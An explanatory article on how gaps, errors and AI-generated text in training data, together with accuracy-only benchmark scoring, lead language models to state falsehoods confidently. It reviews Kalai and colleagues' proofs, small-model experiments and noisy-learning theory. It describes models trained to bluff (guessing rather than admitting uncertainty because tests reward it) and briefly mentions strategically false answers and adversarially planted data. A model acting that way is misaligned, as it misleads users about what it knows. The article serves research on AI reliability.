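# How gaps and unverified content in training data lead advanced AI systems to state falsehoods confidently

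## The claim, and three ways data can cause a false answer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take most of their factual knowledge from text. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths. One explanation is that gaps and mistakes in the text lead to false answers, and that a more intelligent model will do no better because intelligence cannot replace evidence. A brilliant historian with no records from a village cannot work out who its blacksmith was in 1740. On this view, a model without those records cannot work it out either, but is liable to name somebody anyway.

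The claim comes in three strengths. The weak claim is that any system, however capable, will make some errors. The conditional claim is that a system will err wherever its data is missing or false and it has no other way to check the answer, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a software test. The strong claim is that no gain in intelligence reduces these errors. If that is right, even a superintelligent system (a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task) would do no better than today's models on the same data.

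Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, and it is little evidence against a machine's intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Researchers can test the conditional claim now, for instance by planting false documents in a model's training text and seeing what it answers afterwards. The strong claim is about machines that nobody has built. Comparing weaker with stronger models gives a hint about whether it is true, but beyond that researchers can only argue for or against it.

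That argument appears mostly in essays and commentary, and it has no agreed wording. The nearest thing to a standard statement is probably in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which lists the need for data among the things that could hold back a very powerful AI. His example is particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help much there, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He rejects the sweeping version of the claim, since an AI could run its own experiments. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, arguing that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. *Superintelligence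 Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) looks for limits that would apply even to an arbitrarily capable mind. On the other side, *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues that a false belief becomes more fragile as the AI holding it gets smarter.

Amodei's physicists are stuck without data, but they don't have to be wrong, because they can say that nobody knows which theory is right. The essays about superintelligence mostly don't explain why an AI system that cannot know an answer would confidently state a false one.

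The slogan for this claim is "garbage in, garbage out". Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces an article of 10 November 1957 from The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, which reports the phrase as slang among the US Army's computer mathematicians. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor who is often credited with the phrase, recalled coining it while teaching a course in 1958 or 1959, after the article appeared, according to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* The idea is older than the phrase. The Daily Omnivore's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2015) quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of a programmable computer, complaining that people had twice asked him whether wrong figures would produce right answers. *GIGO (1961)*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, reproduces a 1961 Los Angeles Times complaint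 that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves.

It only partly fits language models. A payroll program with an empty input field would typically print a blank or stop, but a language model with no relevant information can still give a plausible answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Take one question: what is Edda Quill's birthday? Quill is invented, a bridge engineer who retired decades ago and left few traces online.

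In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that actually come next get a high probability. From many biographies, the model learns that a date follows a name and "was born on". If hundreds of pages gave Quill's birthday as 9 May, the model would put most of its probability on 9 May. If no page gives it, the model still predicts a date, but its probability is spread across the calendar, and any date it produces reads exactly like a correct one.

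Next comes post-training, in which developers use examples, human ratings or automatic rewards to turn the text predictor into a model that answers questions. Quill's birthday is unlikely to appear at this stage, but post-training can change how the model turns that spread of probabilities into an answer. The model may learn to name a date, to hedge ("some time in spring"), or to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

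Retrieval means looking up documents when somebody asks a question, instead of recalling what the model learned in training. A chatbot with web search might find Quill's birthday in a scanned parish newsletter, in which case the gap in its training data no longer matters. It might also find nothing and fall back on recall, or find a page with the wrong date. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a retrieval failure from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated answer among the search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Retrieval does improve accuracy on the whole, but answers are still not fully accurate, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026).

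### Hallucinations, lies and slips of reasoning

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces and presents as fact. The word is a loose metaphor, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these errors differ fundamentally from hallucinations in human perception. A common narrower usage reserves the word for output with no basis in the training data or the user's prompt. That usage would exclude a falsehood the model repeats from a thousand websites, and with it a good part of the problem, so the broad sense is more useful. A confident falsehood is any false answer given without a sign of doubt, whatever its cause.

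A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are correct. A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being Quill's birthday, and does the same for thousands of people as obscure as she is. It is well calibrated, because each date has a probability of 1 in 365 and about 1 in 365 turns out right. But if it picks one date for each person and states it without mentioning the uncertainty, about 364 in 365 of its answers will be false.

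A false answer that arises in these ways is not a lie, because a liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive. Shao separates hallucinations from much human misinformation on this basis because, in Shao's account, the model produces them without beliefs or communicative goals. An AI system that gave false answers strategically would be a different problem, and filling gaps in its training data would not obviously fix it.

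Errors of reasoning should also be kept separate from errors caused by training data. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The right answer is 1, and the question contains everything needed to find it, so a gap in the training data can't explain the mistake. A model can also reason well from false premises. Language Log's *Garbage in garbage out* describes this using a distinction from logic. An argument can be valid, with every step following from the one before, and still be unsound because a premise is false. More intelligence should help a model count letters, but according to the strong claim it doesn't help with false premises.

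### Three causes in the data

The simplest cause is a data gap, a fact or subject on which the training data contains little or nothing. No document gives Quill's birthday, so the model has only the general form of a birthday to work from. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, without web search, they got three different titles, all wrong. Such disagreement suggests a data gap, because answers from a common source would tend to match.

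Shao distinguishes questions on which humans lack reliable knowledge from questions where the knowledge exists but the model cannot reach it. If Quill's birthday is in a register that nobody has scanned, the model cannot reach it, and scanning the register would solve the problem. Nobody knows the cure for a disease that no one can yet treat, and only research can find it. Adding more text of the kind the model already has is not enough in either case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* therefore treats coverage as a separate bottleneck from the quantity and quality of data.

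A model can also go wrong when it has plenty of data, because some of the data is false. Suppose two hundred health websites claim that vinegar baths cure shingles, most of them having copied it from one another, and a handful of medical pages contradict them. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the text whether or not it is true, so the model may well learn the claim the way it learns that Paris is in France. It would then put most of its probability on the wrong answer instead of spreading it over several, and it could give the same false answer each time someone asked.

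Much more of the text is unverified content than outright falsehood. Nobody has checked the claims in this content, which may be true, unproven or false. Even good journals contain a lot of it. In a 2015 test that Kellogg Insight describes, 60 percent of randomly selected psychology papers from the highest-quality journals failed to replicate, meaning that a repeat of the experiment did not produce the same result. A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false, since the repeat can go wrong too, but it does show that the finding was less certain than readers supposed. Some published research is also fabricated. According to a New York Sun report reprinted by Language Log, the number of suspected articles from "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated research articles, doubles every year and a half, while the number of scientific publications as a whole doubles every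 fifteen years. The suspected articles are growing from a small base and are not all proven fakes, but a model that trains on scientific papers will take in some paper-mill articles.

AI-generated text adds another cause, the AI-filled gap, which starts as missing information and ends as a falsehood. Suppose a local-history website has a language model write a biography of Edda Quill. The model makes up a birthday, 14 March 1931, because biographies usually include one. A year later, another model trains on that page, or a search tool retrieves it. The date now has a web source, and the wording gives the later model no sign that nobody checked a birth certificate. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) warns that generative AI is already flooding research with text, figures and citations that are partly or wholly false and very hard to detect.

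A gap filled by AI is in one respect worse than the gap itself, because an empty search result at least gives a reason for caution. A search for Quill's birthday found nothing before the biography appeared, but now it returns the date the AI supplied.

### Training that rewards guessing

Missing data alone does not produce a falsehood. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state anything false, but it would be useless. Something else must cause a model that lacks the information to name a date.

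They mainly suspect the way developers score models, though they also prove that pretraining leads to some errors even when the text contains none. Most of the leading tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. On a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses will make about 997 false statements but score about three points, which ranks it above a model that always abstains. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore tuning it to bluff, whether or not anybody intends that.

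Other goals add to the pressure from test scores. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that companies optimise their systems for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. He calls the products "plausibility engines". Klein runs a company that sells AI, so he has a stake in the comparison, but his point about objectives doesn't depend on that stake.

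Rewards for guessing matter most where the data has a gap. The model's probabilities are spread over many answers in that case, and a different scoring rule could teach it to say "I don't know" when asked for Quill's birthday. The same rule would do much less to prevent the false claim about vinegar baths. Two hundred websites repeat that claim, so the model may give it a high probability, and rewarding the model for abstaining when unsure would then not stop it from repeating the claim.

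## Mathematical results on missing facts and guessing

A model trained only on true sentences would still invent birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version of this for simplified training in which each document states at most one fact and no document states a falsehood. They distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared. Arbitrary facts follow no such rule. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Knowing what other people ate doesn't reveal whether the sentence is true, and far more sentences of that form are false than true.

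A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to lunches it has not read about, because people will keep posting about their lunches. When someone uses the same model to write, it will therefore sometimes describe specific lunches it has not read about, and nearly all of them never happened.

This first theorem covered only models that write freely. In September 2025, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is the source of the birthday and dissertation tests above. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Both versions assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text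 to raise the rate of false answers further.

### The Is-It-Valid test

The 2025 proof compares two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. It considers a finite set of plausible strings, leaving out gibberish, and divides it into V, the valid strings, and E, the errors. For birthdays, V contains the statements with the right date, plus "I don't know", and E contains the statements with a wrong date. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives every error a probability of zero because the data is clean. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the strings in E, which is how often the model produces a falsehood.

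Now imagine a test made of single strings, each of which the test-taker must label as valid or as an error. Half of the strings come from the training distribution, so they are all valid. The other half are errors, each as likely to come up as any other. Nobody trained the model for this test, but its probabilities can serve as a classifier. If the model gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the string valid. Otherwise label it an error. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, short for the "Is-It-Valid" error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

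err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, and it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the total probability that the training text gives to the same strings.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two possible labelling mistakes separately. Suppose the model gives some false string a probability above 1/|E|, so that the classifier wrongly labels it valid. That string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half the test consists of false strings, all equally likely. The model produces the string with a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

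The other mistake is to reject a true string because the model gives it too little probability. If such strings make up 30 percent of the training text, they make up 15 percent of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30 percent of its probability on strings below the threshold. True strings can receive very little of that, since each gets at most 1/|E| and there are only |V| of them. The rest of the 30 percent must go to false strings.

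For people like Edda Quill, the theorem's bound is very close to the actual error rate. Suppose p is text that states the true birthdays of a thousand equally obscure engineers, all equally often. A model that has learned the names but none of the dates spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 combinations of name and date. Each combination gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels them all errors. It is right about every false string and wrong about every true one, so err_iiv is one half. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both of which are about 99.7 percent.

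δ should be small in a real model because pretraining keeps adjusting the model as long as easy improvements exist. If the model gave the strings above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would be an easy way to improve its predictions. However, a model can have a small δ without having learned anything, since one that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero. The argument doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time or being a neural network, so it would also apply to other designs.

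### What one-off facts say about missing ones

Applying the theorem requires knowing how much of the relevant knowledge is missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose we have a large pile of obituaries, each giving one person's birthday. If we draw one at random, its birthday is new to the rest of the pile exactly when no other obituary gives it. The share of obituaries whose birthday appears only once is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next obituary to arrive will give a birthday missing from the pile. If a fifth of the obituaries are one-offs, about a fifth of those still to come will give birthdays missing from the pile.

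Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, counting repeats. If a thousand examples give Einstein's birthday 800 times and the birthdays of 200 other people once each, the singleton rate is 0.2, even though 200 of the 201 birthdays are singletons.

Their theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that the right answer to each question is a random pick from a list of equally likely options, and that one answer gives no clue to another. Some training examples may say "I don't know" instead of answering. For any learning algorithm that sees N training examples, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

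err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the true answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in which examples end up in the training data, and it shrinks as the data grows.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.2, a million training examples give a luck term of 0.118 and a bound of about 0.08 − δ. With 100 million examples, the luck term falls to 0.015 and the bound rises to about 0.18 − δ. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a 20 percent singleton rate means hallucinating on at least 20 percent of birthday facts, is thus an approximation that holds for very large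 data sets and well-calibrated models.

They also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. For 100 million examples, their second formula gives an error rate of at most 0.201. The algorithm that achieves this memorises every date it has seen. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears for that person in the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random.

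That algorithm shows why adding more "I don't know" statements to the training text isn't enough. Suppose writers who mention obscure engineers' birthdays say "date unknown" 30 percent of the time. A calibrated model will also say "date unknown" 30 percent of the time and make up a date the other 70 percent. It copies how often writers abstain, but their reasons for abstaining are unrelated to what the model has seen.

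The result holds for "any learning algorithm", so it is relevant to much more capable systems. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues observe that if the training data holds no information about Quill's birthday, the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. No learner can beat chance at guessing it. But real facts are rarely so isolated. If a colleague's memoir mentions Quill's birthday party in the week the bridge opened, a reader who can date the opening can narrow 365 days down to seven. A more intelligent system could infer some apparently arbitrary facts in this way, and the theorem covers only those that remain arbitrary.

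It also doesn't explain invented references, which are among the most notorious errors of language models. Titles of academic papers usually appear many times, on the author's website, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database built from the same text.

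A model too simple for its task will fail even with unlimited data. The 2025 paper gives the example of the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of..." should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model has only the words "out of" to work from in both cases, so it makes the same prediction for each and will be wrong at least half the time. The letter-counting failures described earlier have a similar cause. Models process text in chunks, and DEEPSEEK may reach them as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, probably with much the same training data as the model that failed.

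### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by changing how often facts occur and how well calibrated the model is. They use "monofact", a term taken from Kalai and Vempala, to mean a fact that appears once.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the records unevenly, so that in some data sets most records appeared many times and in others almost every record appeared once. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then produced 10,000 of its own. As the share of monofacts went from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate climbed in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The rate can stay below the monofact share under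 the formula because the models also became less calibrated as the share rose.

In the second round, Miao and Kearns used two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, which are small versions of the kind of network behind today's chatbots. They trained these models further on invented biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Monofact rates ran from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Again, models trained on data with fewer monofacts hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

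The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small part of the training data. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 records, about 6 percent of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged. For the smallest T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times during the last third of training, and hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent.

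The technique is less dependable than that figure suggests. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Repetition at both ends had little or no effect in any of the four models. Miao and Kearns offer a guess about the difference in design but didn't test it.

The 40 percent fall also applies to free writing, where the model picks its own subjects. The proposed explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces facts it barely learned less often. When the model was prompted for particular facts, its accuracy stayed roughly the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. A model like this makes fewer false statements partly because it writes more about what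 it has memorised, which doesn't help someone who asks about Quill.

These experiments support the direction of the relation better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied a lot between models, and they didn't try to fit the formula precisely. Their networks are tiny by current standards. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so the check was not entirely independent.

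If the results carry over to large models, they are relevant to how developers clean training data. Developers usually delete duplicate documents before training, which turns repeated facts into facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns argue that this may be a mistake for facts, although they concede that heavy repetition could make a model worse at learning general rules.

### Why guessing survives post-training

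Post-training could in principle stop these errors, because a finished chatbot does not need to reproduce the statistics of its training text. It often does reduce hallucination. But right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, as the thousand birthday questions showed. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being correct. This is true even for a model with web search when the search finds nothing.

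"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions imply that an admission of ignorance would get a 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations would get a 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong because it declined to answer most of the time. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. But when the question said that only correct answers counted and told the model to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's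 accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. GPT-5-mini had apparently known just as much as o4-mini but guessed less often.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. For a confidence target t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering scores q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. For 0.75, the September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds. The Nature version has 3. At that penalty, a blind guess at Quill's birthday loses almost three points on average.

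India's JEE and NEET entrance exams penalize or have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have applied such penalties to language models too, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's answer is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. They want the rule stated in the question, so the model can act on it, and included in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test if every other test rewards bluffing.

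In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They compared plain answers with answers given under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy only, plain | Accuracy only, with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, plain | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
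|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop the safeguard for all four models, although it reduces errors in each of them. With a stated penalty of 1, the same developer would keep it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little to bring their scores up to zero.

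Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard wins when the stated penalty is zero. That comparison is weaker because they changed the safeguard for it, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a safer system, but not that training models under such a rule would reduce hallucinations. The claim that benchmark scores are a main reason why models bluff rests more on the incentive argument than on any direct test. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that the incentive is weaker than it looks, since OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that exams differ from ordinary use. People asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form almost never say how confident they want it to be, so the model would have to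 judge the stakes itself.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli is titled *Hallucination is Inevitable*, and Scientific American ran an article the same year headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and colleagues reply to both that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining and nothing else. Their counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

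Their theorem allows for such a system. Suppose the model in the example of the thousand engineers always says "I don't know". It gives the true dates no probability, so err_iiv is still one half. But it puts all its probability on a sentence that never occurs in that text, so δ equals 1 and the lower bound drops to just below zero. The model can be free of errors because it predicts the text so badly. Kalai and Vempala had already warned in 2024 that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title suggests that it is.

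In this argument, "calibrated" refers narrowly to how well a model matches its training text. A chatbot that abstains on Quill's birthday departs from that text and so has a larger δ, but it may still estimate its own uncertainty very well. It needs to do so in order to abstain at the right times. In practice, both kinds of calibration can get worse together. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after post-training. But the theorem does not require a model to become worse at estimating its uncertainty in order to stop making things up.

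The counterexample shows that not every possible system must hallucinate. But a database with a calculator can answer very little, so it doesn't show that a more useful system could avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues cite work on this tradeoff by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas. They report that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A developer can choose how to balance these two failures, but cannot make a wide-ranging chatbot that is never wrong just by training it on more text.

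Even a system that had read everything could not answer some questions. If asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message, it would have all the information it needed but no feasible way to compute the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and his co-authors' finding that AI systems make errors on computationally hard problems, and they agree that even a superhuman AI could not escape the limits of computation. "I don't know" is a valid answer to such questions too.

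The mathematics partly supports the claim that intelligence cannot replace evidence. No learner can recover a fact that is arbitrary and absent from the data. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy, but a system with a different goal could say it doesn't know.

These results all assume that the training data contains no errors. The database in the counterexample never hallucinates because its entries are also correct. If its compilers had included the vinegar cure for shingles, the database would return that false claim.

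## When false data averages out and when it does not

False training data does not always lead to false answers. Suppose a hundred web pages give Edda Quill's birthday and thirty of them mistype it. The mistakes will be scattered across the calendar, so the correct date, 9 May, will still be by far the most common. These errors are random, meaning they disagree with one another and follow no rule. The vinegar cure for shingles is a systematic error, because two hundred websites make the same false claim. Errors that differ from one another are also systematic if they follow a rule that a model can learn, as when an archivist enters every date one day late.

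### How much random error a learner can tolerate

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs officer who must learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the officer searches every traveller and records whether they were smuggling. Each record has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others. The officer has a finite list of possible rules, such as "everyone who looks nervous is smuggling", and one rule on the list is exactly right.

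If all the records were correct, the officer could discard any rule that conflicted with even one of them. With errors in the records, that method can throw out the true rule. Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule with the fewest conflicts. Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. It conflicts with a record when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, so

conflict rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

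The true rule has d = 0, so it conflicts only with the false records. If η is below one half, every other rule conflicts with more records. For example, if 30 percent of the records are false, the true rule conflicts with 30 percent of all records, and a rule that misjudges a tenth of travellers conflicts with 34 percent. With enough records, the officer can detect that difference without knowing which records are false.

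The number of records needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, because a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples to detect. An error rate of 10 percent multiplies the number by about 1.6, 30 percent by about 6, 45 percent by 100 and 49 percent by 2,500. At 50 percent, every rule conflicts with half the records, so no amount of data helps. Above 50 percent, the records support the opposite of the truth.

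Even with enough records, finding the best rule may take an unreasonable amount of time. Angluin and Laird show that the search is infeasible in general, but they give an efficient method for one important class of rules.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast it with work by Kearns and Li on malicious errors, where an adversary chooses some of the examples. For most kinds of rule, no algorithm can reliably get its error rate down to 5 percent if the adversary controls at least 5 percent of the examples. Given enough records, the customs officer could reach that target with 45 percent random errors, but not if a smuggling ring wrote 5 percent of the records.

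### Majority votes, copies and chess

Suppose eleven websites answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that at least six of them are right is about 92 percent. If all eleven instead copied their answer from one page that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 70 percent of the time. The same is true if only six copied that page, because six matching answers are a majority of eleven. The two hundred websites about vinegar baths may therefore contain little more evidence than the one page that most of them copied.

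When a question has only two possible answers, a majority vote among sources that are usually wrong is less accurate than a single source. If each of the eleven websites were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right only about 25 percent of the time. But many questions have dozens of possible wrong answers. Random errors are then spread across those answers, so the correct one can get the most votes even when far fewer than half of the sources give it.

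A language model can take this kind of vote without being designed to, because pretraining gives each answer a probability close to its frequency in the text. Whether the vote improves the model's answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable options. At a temperature of 1, it picks options in proportion to their probabilities, so it reproduces its sources' mistakes about as often as they made them. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable option. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that if all the sources cover the same questions equally, a model at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them. A model at a low temperature can beat the best source if the sources' most common answers are better on the whole than those of any one source.

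Researchers tested this on chess by training models with 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on written records of games from the website Lichess. The models saw moves and results, but not the board or the rules. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their most common move in a position tends to be better than the typical player's. Much of the gain came from relatively few positions, where choosing the popular move avoided a serious mistake.

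The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer errors to cancel out. They measured the variety of moves in common positions, which fell as the rating limit rose. That fits their explanation, but they didn't change variety while holding skill fixed. They also say that averaging only removes errors and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

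Three of the same researchers later tested the idea on facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They simulated people writing about a fictional world. Each writer had the right belief about only 20 percent of the facts and randomly drawn false beliefs about the rest. For a typical fact, about twenty of 100 writers agreed on the truth, while the other eighty held various false beliefs. A small model trained on 100 such writers completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single writer.

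Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. They therefore ran a second simulation in which each writer knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in a specialty, and wrote mostly about those facts. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Experts can outweigh many more people who know nothing about a subject if those people mostly don't write about it. On the web, they often do, as the shingles example shows. The simulation also appears to draw each writer's mistakes separately, so it may not include any false belief that most writers share.

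Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could fill a gap by combining facts. If one writer knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, someone who reads both can work out where the bridge's designer was born, even though neither writer knows. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, while a simple shortcut would have scored 20 percent. The model answered more than 60 percent correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step. The writers in this test made no false statements, so the test shows only that a model can work out some unstated facts when the facts it combines are reliable.

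### When two accounts fit equally well

Suppose historians have two chronicles of a village, and the second dates every event ten years later than the first. Each chronicle is consistent, and equal numbers of later writers copied each. The texts would be the same whichever chronicle was right, so a program that reads only these texts must give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one.

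Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the same conclusion:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the texts if the first account is true ÷ probability of the texts if the second is true)

If both accounts predict the texts equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds for any learner, however intelligent.

A learner can still break the tie if it started with a preference for simpler accounts or has other evidence. If both chronicles mention an eclipse, for example, an astronomical table could settle the year. A more capable learner would presumably notice more such connections. The impossibility argument therefore applies only to a falsehood that fits everything the learner has, which is much harder to produce than one that is merely consistent with itself.

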